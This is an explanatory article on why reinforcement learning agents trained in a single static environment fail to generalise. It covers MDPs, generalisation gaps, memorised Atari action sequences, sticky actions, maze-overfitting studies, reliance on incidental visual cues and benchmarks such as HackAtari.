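# Why agents trained in one static environment fail to generalise, and the benchmarks that test for it

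## Agents, environments and the gap between training and test scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and learns by trial and error to favour the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video and board games, steer robots and, more recently, use a language model to operate websites and software tools. These programs often score very well in the environment where they trained and badly in one that looks nearly the same to a human observer. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes programs that master ten levels of a video game and then fail on the eleventh. Researchers cannot detect this weakness from the training score alone.

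The vocabulary comes largely from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, whose chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the world in two. The agent is the system that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. The line between them runs closer in than one might expect: a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is always a single number, along with the next observation. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. It is usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the numbers inside that network. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, such as one game or one trip through a maze. The return is the total reward collected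 in an episode of T steps:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an environment as M = (S, A, P, r, ρ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The function r gives the reward, and ρ is the distribution from which each episode's starting state is drawn. The process is called "Markov" because each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so P depends only on s and a, not on how the agent reached s.

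The textbook's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back and recharge. Searching on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. Searching on a low battery drains it completely with probability 1 − β, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Each can earns a reward of 1. These states, actions, probabilities and rewards define the whole environment. Anyone who knows them can calculate the best policy, but a reinforcement learning agent has to find it by acting.

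An agent often sees only part of the state, for example a camera image, and the model is then a partially observable MDP. Training algorithms also commonly maximise a discounted return, in which a reward that arrives k steps later counts for only γᵏ of its value, with γ a little below 1. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviews the platform on which programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games. It notes that agents generally do better when they train on the discounted sum, even though researchers score them on the undiscounted one.

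### Contexts and the generalisation gap

An MDP has one set of probabilities and one reward rule. Fit the can-collecting robot with a weaker battery and α falls, so the robot now faces a different MDP with the same states and actions. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave a name to families of this kind. A contextual MDP adds a set C of contexts, and each context c picks out one ordinary MDP:

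M_c = (S, A, P_c, r_c, ρ_c)

The motivating example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location or device. These traits, called the context, stay fixed for the whole visit, and the website may have to infer them from the visitor's clicks.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to agents with neural-network policies. In this setting, the context is typically the random seed, identification number or list of parameters that selects which level of a game the agent gets. It determines everything about the episode except the available actions, and it changes only between episodes. Chance events within an episode are not part of the context. In a helicopter-hovering task from *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and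 colleagues), for example, the context is the unknown wind velocity, which is unique to each trial, while a random gust within the trial would be part of P.

Whether an agent can see the context makes a large difference to its reward. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, separates context-oblivious policies, which act on the state alone, from context-aware ones, which also use the context. In his toy example, the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only when they differ. If both contexts are equally common, a policy that cannot see the context averages one half whatever it does, while one that sees it can earn 1 every time.

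Write R(π, C) for the average return of policy π over a set of contexts C. The generalisation gap is then

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the gap is reversed to test loss minus training loss because a lower loss is better. Kirk and colleagues treat the gap as a supplement to the test return, since a policy that acts at random in every context also has a gap near zero. The test return measures zero-shot transfer, meaning the agent gets no further training in the test contexts, although a policy with memory can still adjust its behaviour within an episode.

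The meaning of the gap between training and test scores depends on which contexts the experimenter chooses for each. If training and testing use the same single context, the gap is zero whatever the policy has learned. An agent trained on one context, with the same rules, appearance and interface in every episode, is trained in a single static environment.

The experimenter can instead draw training and test contexts from one distribution, usually through procedural generation, which produces levels automatically from random seeds. In Procgen, OpenAI's suite of procedurally generated games, the standard protocol is to train on a fixed set of 200 levels and test on the generator's full range. CoinRun, a platform game built by Cobbe and colleagues, takes the same approach. The test levels are new to the agent, but they differ from the training levels only in the ways that the training levels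 differ from one another.

Test contexts can also come from a different distribution than the training contexts, as when a robot trained in a simulator has to work in a real room. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of test by sampling twenty contexts for training, twenty for interpolation and twenty for extrapolation, with no overlap. ALFWorld, a text-based household game, offers a similar split for language-model agents. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses its 3,553 training tasks and tests on 140 tasks from the same distribution and 134 from outside it. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to design contextual MDPs in which agents cannot generalise to new contexts without strong prior knowledge of them, so any claim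 of generalisation rests on some assumption about what the contexts share.

### Why researchers tested where they trained

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly did not use a separate test set, which has long been standard in supervised learning. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers working with Atari games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control jointed bodies, evaluated each policy in exactly the environment where it had trained. On the original Atari platform, even the starting state never varied.

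A supervised learner trains on a fixed collection of examples and may memorise them, so the experimenter holds some back for testing. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, and a simulator can supply as many new episodes as needed. Whiteson and colleagues concluded that overfitting to a particular batch of data was typically not a concern in this setting. That reasoning holds for new episodes of the same MDP, but not when the agent later meets another level, because all the episodes of one level share a single context.

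Researchers were also mostly comparing learning algorithms, and the trained policy was a by-product. The Atari platform was meant to help them find a general algorithm that could learn dozens of different games without game-specific information, starting afresh on each. The platform's creators split the games into training and test sets, but they used the split to choose hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a designer picks by hand. Machado and colleagues even recommended dropping the separate evaluation phase and reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, because an agent should perform well while it learns. That measure is sensible for questions about learning speed and stability. But *ToyBox* (2018), a proposal for modifiable Atari games, argues that claims about higher-level reasoning or generalisation need more than another run in the same game.

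Whiteson and colleagues raised a related concern that a designer with unlimited access to the simulator can tune an algorithm until it suits that one environment. In the extreme case, an "algorithm" for the Mountain Car benchmark could output the known best policy from the start and beat every competitor that learns. They addressed this by drawing the test environments from a distribution, so that no designer could know in advance which one the agent would face.

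Supervised learning uses regularisation techniques to discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that deep reinforcement learning seldom used them because agents were tested in the same environments they trained in, where the techniques brought no visible benefit.

### How language-model agents learn

A language model becomes an agent when software carries out the actions it writes. The model reads an instruction and the record of the episode so far, then writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search query or a click, and the environment returns the result as text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, treats the model as the policy and everything outside its text generation, including memory access, as the environment. One way to train an agent is imitation, here called trajectory fine-tuning. Developers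 collect successful episodes from people or stronger models and make the recorded actions more probable by minimising −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) over the recorded pairs of state and action. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model never observes the outcomes of its own actions in this training, so its errors compound once it strays from the recorded path. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts the task itself. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), it makes eight attempts per task, the environment scores each finished attempt between 0 and 1, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions in the better attempts. Earlier reinforcement training of language models ended each episode after a single answer, whereas an agent's episode runs over many steps (Zhang, Geng and colleagues,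 2025, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). Developers often use imitation first and then reinforcement. MiniMax used imitation to give M2 a starting point for reinforcement, and the review *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same order in a number of other systems.

Testing agents in their training environment has also carried over to reinforcement fine-tuning. Xi and colleagues write that most evaluations train and test in the same environment, often on closely overlapping tasks, while an agent in real use meets unfamiliar observations and action interfaces. Some of these changes are more than a change of context, because a contextual MDP keeps the set of actions fixed. Moving from a web shop to a household game changes that set, so it counts as a move to another environment.

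### Four policies with the same training score

A perfect training score can leave much unknown about what an agent has learned. In a small example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a walled 5×5 grid, with a key in the top-right corner and a red tile on the wall directly above the key. The screen shows the grid, the key, the tile and a legend stating what each of four buttons does. Reaching the key earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the agent hasn't reached the key after 20 button presses, the episode ends with no reward. Every training episode uses this same setup.

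Policy A presses "right" four times and "up" four times, whatever the screen shows. Policy B walks to the square beside the red tile. Policy C walks to the key. Policy D also walks to the key, but first reads the legend to find out which direction each button moves it. In the training environment, all four reach the key in eight moves and score 1. The table gives their average returns when the experimenter changes one thing about that environment at a time, with no further training.

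| Policy | Training | Each move fails with probability 0.1 | Red tile painted elsewhere | Key and tile moved together | "Up" and "down" buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed sequence of 8 moves | 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: walks to the red tile | 1 | about 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: walks to the key | 1 | about 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: reads the legend, then walks to the key | 1 | about 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

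Failed moves are a form of noise, a random disturbance of what the agent observes, does or is told. A failed move leaves the agent where it was. Policy A reaches the key only if all eight moves work, which happens with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so its generalisation gap on this test is 0.57. After a failed move, the other policies look at the screen again and repeat the press. With 20 presses available, the chance that fewer than eight succeed is about four in a billion.

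Painting the tile or moving the key changes the setting, meaning the layout, appearance, opponents or physical parameters that hold for a whole episode. If the key stays where it is and the red tile is painted on the wall below the bottom-right corner, policy B walks to the tile and waits there until the episode ends, while the other three policies score the same as before. If the key and tile instead move together to the top-left corner, policy A travels along the bottom row and up the right-hand side and never comes near them, while B succeeds because the tile still marks the key's location. A's memorised sequence and B's reliance on the tile are both shortcuts, meaning strategies that earn reward in training but are not what the task requires.

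Swapping the buttons is a permutation, a renaming or reordering of actions, tools or inputs that leaves the task unchanged. Policies A, B and C all end up pressing "up" against the bottom wall until time runs out. Benad and colleagues built a benchmark around such swaps and reversals. They call these contexts non-overlapping, meaning that a policy with neither memory nor knowledge of the context must do badly in at least one of them. An agent with memory could still reach the key without reading the legend, by pressing "up", seeing that nothing happened and trying "down", so success on this test does not prove that the agent reads.

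Agents that perform equally well in training can rely on different information. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) trained some agents on Atari frames with added "hint pixels" that gave away an expert player's choice of action. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels, so they had to attend to the game. All the agents matched or beat human baselines, and watching them play did not reveal which group an agent belonged to. Telling them apart required saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents that all earned the optimal reward in training could have drastically different test scores.

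Policy A is still good enough for some purposes. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, which is customising to the conditions an agent is meant for, from overfitting, which is customising to the evaluation at the expense of those conditions. If the grid never changes and no move ever fails, A does the job as well as D. If the key will move but nobody will rewire the buttons, C is enough. A failure in one of the table's columns is a fault only if the agent will meet that column's conditions in use.

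## Memorised action sequences

An environment is deterministic when the same action in the same state always has the same result. If every episode also starts in the same state, the agent's actions determine every later screen image and reward. A list of button presses that scored well once will then earn the same score every time, and the agent can replay it without looking at the screen. Policy A in the grid example was such a list. This kind of policy is called open-loop because its action depends only on the time step, a_t = f(t). A closed-loop policy chooses its action based on what the agent observes, a_t = π(o_t).

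*The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains why Atari games are deterministic for a program even when they seem unpredictable to people. The console had no source of randomness, so programmers commonly used a number generator whose starting value was fixed in the cartridge. The game drew from the generator once per frame, including on the title screen, so the numbers a person got depended on how long they took to press start. Other games took their randomness from the player's own actions. In both cases, a program that starts on the same frame and repeats the same presses gets the same game. In *Adventure*, for example, a bat that seems to steal and hide objects at random will repeat the same thefts every time.

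### The Brute

Some of Machado and colleagues built an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this determinism. It keeps a tree of everything it has tried. The root of the tree is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is a history, meaning the whole sequence of actions and observations up to that point. The Brute never interprets the images. It uses them only to tell one history from another, and in a deterministic game the actions alone already do that. The search has four steps:

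1. Starting from the root, the Brute takes the action with the highest recorded value at each node. With a small probability it takes a random action instead.
2. When it tries an action for the first time, it adds a node to the tree and records the reward. One try is enough, because the result will never change.
3. When the episode ends, it works back from the last node to the root and updates the value of each action it took: q(h, a) = r(h, a) + max_b q(h′, b). Here h is the history, r is the reward, h′ is the history that follows, and b ranges over the actions available there. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so q is the best remaining score the Brute has found so far from that point.
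4. In the next episode it replays the best sequence it knows, again with occasional random departures.

Suppose the best game so far earned 300 points, and in the next game a random press at the fortieth decision leads to a total of 350. The update gives that press a higher value than the old choice, so later episodes take the new branch. Random presses become rarer at nodes the Brute has visited often, so the opening stays mostly fixed while the search continues later in the game.

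Trying every action sequence would be impossible, since an episode in these experiments could last 3,600 decisions with 18 possible actions at each. Machado and colleagues argue that because single actions matter little in most Atari games, the Brute can focus on improving a few promising sequences instead.

They compared the Brute with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learns to estimate from the screen image how much reward each action will bring. Both algorithms trained for 50 million frames on each of five games. The table gives their average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, first in the deterministic games and then with sticky actions, a form of noise described below.

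| Game | Brute, deterministic | DQN, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 3,501 | 308 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 4,687 | 428 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,397 | 81 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 673 | 148 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but scored lower on the other three. Machado and colleagues report that *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2015), using a different evaluation protocol, had found the Brute ahead of the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. A researcher who saw only the scores could have taken the Brute for the most capable Atari player yet.

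### Random starts and sticky actions

One way to counter memorisation is to vary the start of each game, either by making the agent wait a random number of frames before it acts or by having it take over partway through a recorded human game. Hausknecht and Stone made an agent that had memorised its games wait up to 499 frames. Its score changed on all 61 games except *Pitfall*, where it scored zero with or without the delay.

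The game is still deterministic after the new start. A search like the Brute can store a separate sequence for each start, and Machado and colleagues note that such methods still perform well. Idle frames also make no difference in *Freeway*. Starting from human games makes scores hard to compare, because an agent that enters a game of *Pong* late may be unable to win the full 21 points.

Sticky actions add noise throughout the episode. If the agent chooses action a_t, the environment executes

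A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action with probability ς

Machado and colleagues set ς to 0.25. A new action then takes effect k frames late with probability 0.75 × 0.25ᵏ, so most actions start on time and few are more than one frame late. Each choice in their experiments lasted five frames, so the chance that the game never executed it was about one in a thousand. If a memorised sequence switches actions 20 times, the chance that every switch happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. As in the grid example, only an agent that watches the screen can adjust to the delays.

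With sticky actions, the Brute's score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, and it lost more than 60% of its score on every game. DQN lost at most 11% on any game. The Brute was trained from scratch under the noise, so its scores reflect a failure to learn as well as a failure to replay action sequences. When the same button presses can lead to different screens, the Brute's tree keeps branching, and the chance of returning to any particular history shrinks exponentially with its length.

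Hausknecht and Stone had already tested how noise affects agents that have finished training. They used two sets of neural networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters networks and keeps the better ones. The first set evolved in the deterministic games. The second evolved with one action in 200 replaced by a random one, and it scored lower but coped better with disturbances. Random actions and repeated actions both ruined the first set's scores, but repeated actions had very little effect on the second set. Random idle frames at the start hurt both sets, so Hausknecht and Stone favoured repeated actions as the source of noise.

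Repeating an action is also less disruptive than substituting a random one. In *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong jump can cost a life. A repeated action is at least one the agent recently chose, and the agent can switch to doing nothing before it reaches the edge. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the Atari platform's official documentation, says the repeat probability was set to 0.25 because that was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag.

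The protocol that Machado and colleagues proposed in 2017 uses sticky actions in both training and scoring. It ends an episode only when the game is over, whereas many researchers had ended training episodes at the first lost life. It also gives the agent all 18 joystick actions in every game, without indicating which ones have an effect.

### Memorised mazes

DQN's steady scores show that it had not simply memorised a sequence of actions, but not whether it could play a level it had never seen. Chiyuan Zhang, Oriol Vinyals, Remi Munos and Samy Bengio tested this in neural-network agents in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They used mazes because they could generate any number of them and hold some back for testing.

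Each maze contained two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode. An agent that failed to take the key within 200 steps lost a point, and the best possible return was 2.1. The agent saw a map of the whole maze. The simplest version was an empty 9×9 room, and two harder versions used a 13×13 grid, one with scattered blocks and the other with winding tunnels. A level's seed fixed its layout. The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on separate levels.

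They then repeated the experiment, but flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training levels with a probability of up to one half. The test levels kept the original rewards. The seed fixed the flips too, so a red diamond might always be good in one level and always bad in the next. At a probability of one half, an object's appearance gives no clue to its value, and an agent can do well only by recognising the level and remembering which objects gave positive rewards. Zhang had earlier run a similar test on image classifiers, which memorised random labels.

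The table gives returns in the simplest mazes, averaged over the three agents with the best training results in each condition.

| Training levels | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Random signs: training | Random signs: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

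With normal rewards, every group of agents reached the maximum return in training, but their test returns ranged from below zero to the maximum. When the signs of the rewards were randomised, the agents memorised up to 1,000 levels almost perfectly. At 10,000 levels they began to reach the limit of what they could memorise, although larger networks still averaged a return of 1.6 in training.

The type of network also affected what the agents learned. These agents used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole map and so tend to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. Networks with and without this structure both earned 2.1 in training on 1,000 normal levels, but on the test levels the convolutional networks earned 2.0 and the others only 1.6.

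The researchers next tested whether random starts, which place the agent at a random point in the maze, and sticky actions would prevent this overfitting, either separately or together. In the simplest mazes, test returns improved a little, but the agents still learned the randomised training levels almost perfectly. In the mazes with blocks, using both made random rewards harder to memorise. In the tunnels, using both made little difference to training scores, and serious overfitting remained.

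The noise also did not reliably detect overfitting. Agents that had trained without noise and did badly on the test levels still scored well when the researchers added sticky actions, random starts or both to the training levels. Even a stickiness of 0.99 barely lowered their scores. In that test, a sticky action repeated what the agent had chosen one step earlier, and a move that was right one square ago usually still leads towards the goal.

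The researchers also tried repeating the last action actually executed, which is how the Atari platform's documentation now defines sticky actions. In this version, high stickiness left every agent nearly motionless. Scores fell in much the same way for agents trained on 10 levels as for those trained on 10,000, so the test still did not distinguish the two groups.

Random starts exposed memorisation in some agents but not in others. One agent trained on ten tunnel mazes solved a training maze from its usual start, even with sticky actions, but when it started in another part of the same maze, it stayed trapped in a corner until time ran out. Another agent, trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, found its way to the right objects from a new start. It had learned to navigate, but it had also memorised which objects were worth taking in each level, and random starts could not detect that.

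### Why noise misses memorised reactions

A memorised sequence assigns an action to each time step. The agents in the maze study had instead memorised a reaction to each state, such as "in this maze, on this square, go left". If a sticky action pushes such an agent one square off its path, it can probably carry on using a reaction memorised for the new square, because agents of this kind choose their actions partly at random and will have visited many of the neighbouring squares during training. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this a "soft" lookup table, meaning one that tolerates small disturbances.

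Sticky actions change the agent's path through a level, while the walls, objects and rewards stay in place. In a contextual MDP, they add noise to the transition probabilities but leave the context unchanged. A policy can therefore react correctly to every state it is likely to reach in the training levels and still have no useful response in a new one. DQN's results on Asterix with sticky actions could reflect either general skill at the game or a large set of memorised reactions. An experimenter has to change the level to find out which, and the study recommends keeping training and test levels separate even when the environment is already noisy.

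### Atari protocols since 2017

*First return then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) still searched for good action sequences after sticky actions were introduced, but as the first stage of training. Its Go-Explore algorithm saves promising states of the deterministic game, reloads them and explores from there. This produces high-scoring sequences that any disturbance would break. The second stage trains a neural network using these sequences as demonstrations, with sticky actions switched on. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare and hard to reach, the sequences averaged 24,758 points. The trained networks averaged 43,791 with sticky actions, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method.

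An earlier version of Go-Explore started a debate about whether researchers should be allowed to switch the noise off during training. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argued in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that training and testing should use the same conditions because this is closer to realistic tasks. The 2020 Go-Explore paper added a variant that returns to earlier states by playing the game, so it can train with noise from the beginning.

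Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements, under the 2017 protocol to measure the protocol's effect on an ordinary learning agent. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record, Rainbow's median score across games was 2.61%, compared with 4.20% calculated from its original results. That drop is nearly as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow. It cannot be attributed to sticky actions alone, because the retrained agent also lost access to the life signal and had to choose from all 18 actions.

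The use of sticky actions still varies. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the platform, *Environments*, lists two standard versions of each game. Version 5 uses sticky actions with a probability of 0.25, while NoFrameskip-v4, which the documentation calls the most popular version, does not use them. By default, both versions offer only the actions that have an effect in the game. This may help explain why *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), which used the full action set, found that most research with sticky actions did not use the full set.

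Some recent work follows the 2017 settings closely. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) applied all three to 57 games in both training and evaluation. Other papers combine the two remedies. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) used sticky actions and up to 30 idle frames at the start, and *VS-Bench* (2025) used a similar combination to test models that take both images and text on *Pong*.

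Sticky actions are also used as a check after training. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) trained its policies in the deterministic game and re-evaluated them with a stickiness of 0.25 to guard against memorisation. This would detect a policy that had learned a fixed list of moves, but could easily miss one that had memorised how to react throughout that particular game.

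## Reliance on incidental cues

An agent can respond to the screen at every step and recover from noise, yet still rely on the wrong feature, as policy B did with the red tile in the grid example. Some shortcuts depend on parts of the observation that have no effect on the task, such as a background, a colour or an on-screen clock. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, call this observational overfitting. Language-model agents can learn similar shortcuts, such as relying on a tool's name.

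In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the player runs to the right and earns reward for the distance covered. Researchers trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and textures in the background. All of these change steadily as Sonic advances, so they indicate how far he has come. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard containing the timer, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 reward.

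Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was about 40. A visible timer also makes it harder to distinguish open-loop from closed-loop policies, because a network can use the clock to replay a memorised sequence while technically responding to its input.

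### Why reward cannot separate the cues

Song and colleagues describe the agent's observation in level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here, s is the underlying state of the game. The function f produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the player, monsters and items. The function g_θ produces features that also depend on the state but look different in each level, such as a scrolling background, and h combines both sets of features into one image. The rules and rewards are the same in every level, so θ changes only what the agent sees.

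In a single level, g_θ never changes, and the agent may be able to infer the state from either set of features. Reward depends only on the state and the action, so two policies that choose the same actions using different features earn the same reward.

A linear version makes this precise. Suppose the state is a list of numbers and the best action is Ps, where P is a fixed matrix. The agent sees two transformed copies of the state, W_c s and W_θ s. The matrix W_c is the same in every level, while W_θ is drawn at random for each one. Neither transformation loses information, so multiplying by the transposed matrix recovers s. A policy can put a weight of α on the first copy and 1 − α on the second:

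a = α P W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps

Every value of α gives the best action in the training level. In a new level θ′, the same policy chooses

a = αPs + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ W_θ′ s

The second term now scrambles the state. Only α = 1 is sure to give the right action in every level, but the training reward does not favour that value.

By default, Song and colleagues' experiments used 100 useful numbers and 1,000 irrelevant ones, and the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant ones. For a simplified problem with one step per episode, they proved that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network, cannot remove the weight on the irrelevant numbers when training starts from random values. Adding linear layers reduced the gap, even though the larger network could express only the same policies as the smaller one. Which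 of the equally rewarded policies the agent learned therefore depended on the network's design and how it was trained.

### The opponent's paddle in *Pong*

In *Pong*, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the ball's height. An agent can therefore line up its own paddle by watching either the ball or the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents had learned to watch the opponent.

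Neither high scores nor saliency maps revealed the agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle. The maps appeared to show sensible reasons for the agent's actions, since a competent player might well glance at the paddle to see where to aim. But saliency maps do not show how an agent uses the parts they highlight.

Two changes to the game exposed the problem. The first made the opponent invisible but left it playing as before, and the agent failed even to catch the ball. The second, called "lazy enemy", made the opponent stop moving after it returned the ball. The screen still looked normal and the opponent was easier to beat, but its paddle no longer showed where the ball was going.

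The researchers discovered the shortcut with an agent whose decisions people can inspect. It lists the objects on the screen and their positions, calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and then chooses an action with a decision tree. The researchers could therefore remove the distance between the two paddles from its inputs and retrain it. The retrained agent played well in the modified games too, so the remaining information was enough for the task. Deleting the suspected cue and retraining gives stronger evidence than a saliency map because it tests what the agent can do without the cue.

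Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues describe reliance on incidental cues as a misaligned goal, but the two problems can occur separately. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle may still be trying to win points, and one that reads the screen correctly can still pursue the wrong goal.

### HackAtari

The lazy opponent is one of the 50 variations on 16 Atari games introduced in *HackAtari* (2024). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues then compared agents with people on 32 variations of 17 games.

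The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which hold information including the positions and colours of objects. HackAtari overwrites selected bytes while the game runs, so researchers do not have to rewrite the game. For example, it can keep a car still by writing the same position on every frame.

Most earlier robustness tests made games harder. People also do worse on harder games, so an agent's lower score may reflect only the added difficulty. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues mainly chose variations that make a game easier or should make no difference, reasoning that a player who understands the game should do at least as well as before.

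They tested six algorithms: DQN, three later variants of it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), and two algorithms that adjust a policy directly, PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained only on the original games, typically for 200 million frames. Testing used sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 and up to 30 idle frames at the start, with no further training. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version. The researchers measured the change in performance relative to random play:

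change = [(M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|

M is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and the subscripts refer to the modified and original games. If an agent beats random play by 40 points in the original game and by 10 in the modified one, the change is −75%. A change of −100% means the agent is no better than random play.

IMPALA lost more than 50% on 10 of 15 games. The table gives raw scores for three of the algorithms in the original game and in the variation, each averaged over the middle half of the episodes.

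| Variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stop at the edge | 27 → 6 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| *Boxing*: player changes colour | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Breakout*: all blocks have one colour | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
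| *Breakout*: paddle and ball change colour | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Kangaroo*: no danger | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Star Gunner*: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Algorithms trained on the same game came to rely on different cues. In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars stopped moving, DQN no longer got the chicken across. IMPALA coped with that variation but lost two thirds of its score when the cars stopped at the edge of the screen. PPO did better in that second variation than in the original game. IMPALA also kept most of its *Pong* score against the lazy opponent, while the other five algorithms all fell to −13 or lower.

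#### The human comparison

People who played the original games and then the variations showed no comparable drop in their scores. The main text of the preprint by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues lists 134 participants, but its appendix reports that 160 people completed the study and that the analysis included 128 of them. The only posted version, dated 27 May 2025, does not explain the discrepancy, though a difference of six people is unlikely to change a contrast this large.

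A more important limitation is that the study does not compare people and agents with the same experience. Participants always played the original first, so they had practised before they played the variation. They also played several episodes of each version and could learn from their mistakes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. People also had years of experience with roads, balls and other games. The study does show that the variations are easy for people, which was its main purpose.

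#### Object-based inputs

Some agents received a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. One version, called binary masks, shows objects as plain shapes and discards their colours, so the agent cannot rely on colour. With this input, a PPO agent scored 96 in *Boxing* both before and after the player changed colour. In *Breakout*, it scored 259 before the paddle and ball changed colour and 256 after.

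The same agent did badly when changes affected objects' behaviour or position. It scored 0 in *Freeway* with stationary cars. In *Boxing*, its score fell from 96 to −65 when the two fighters swapped starting positions, while PPO with ordinary pixels fell from 99 to 57. The comparison is not exact because the binary-mask agents had trained for only 40 million frames. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that object-based inputs mainly protect agents against visual changes.

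### Does a drop on an easier game prove a shortcut?

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Difficulty cannot explain the failure if the game has become easier, but a neural network can also give poor outputs because its input is unlike its training data. For example, an agent that watches only the ball in *Breakout* is watching the right object, but it will still miss if its network does not recognise the ball in a new colour.

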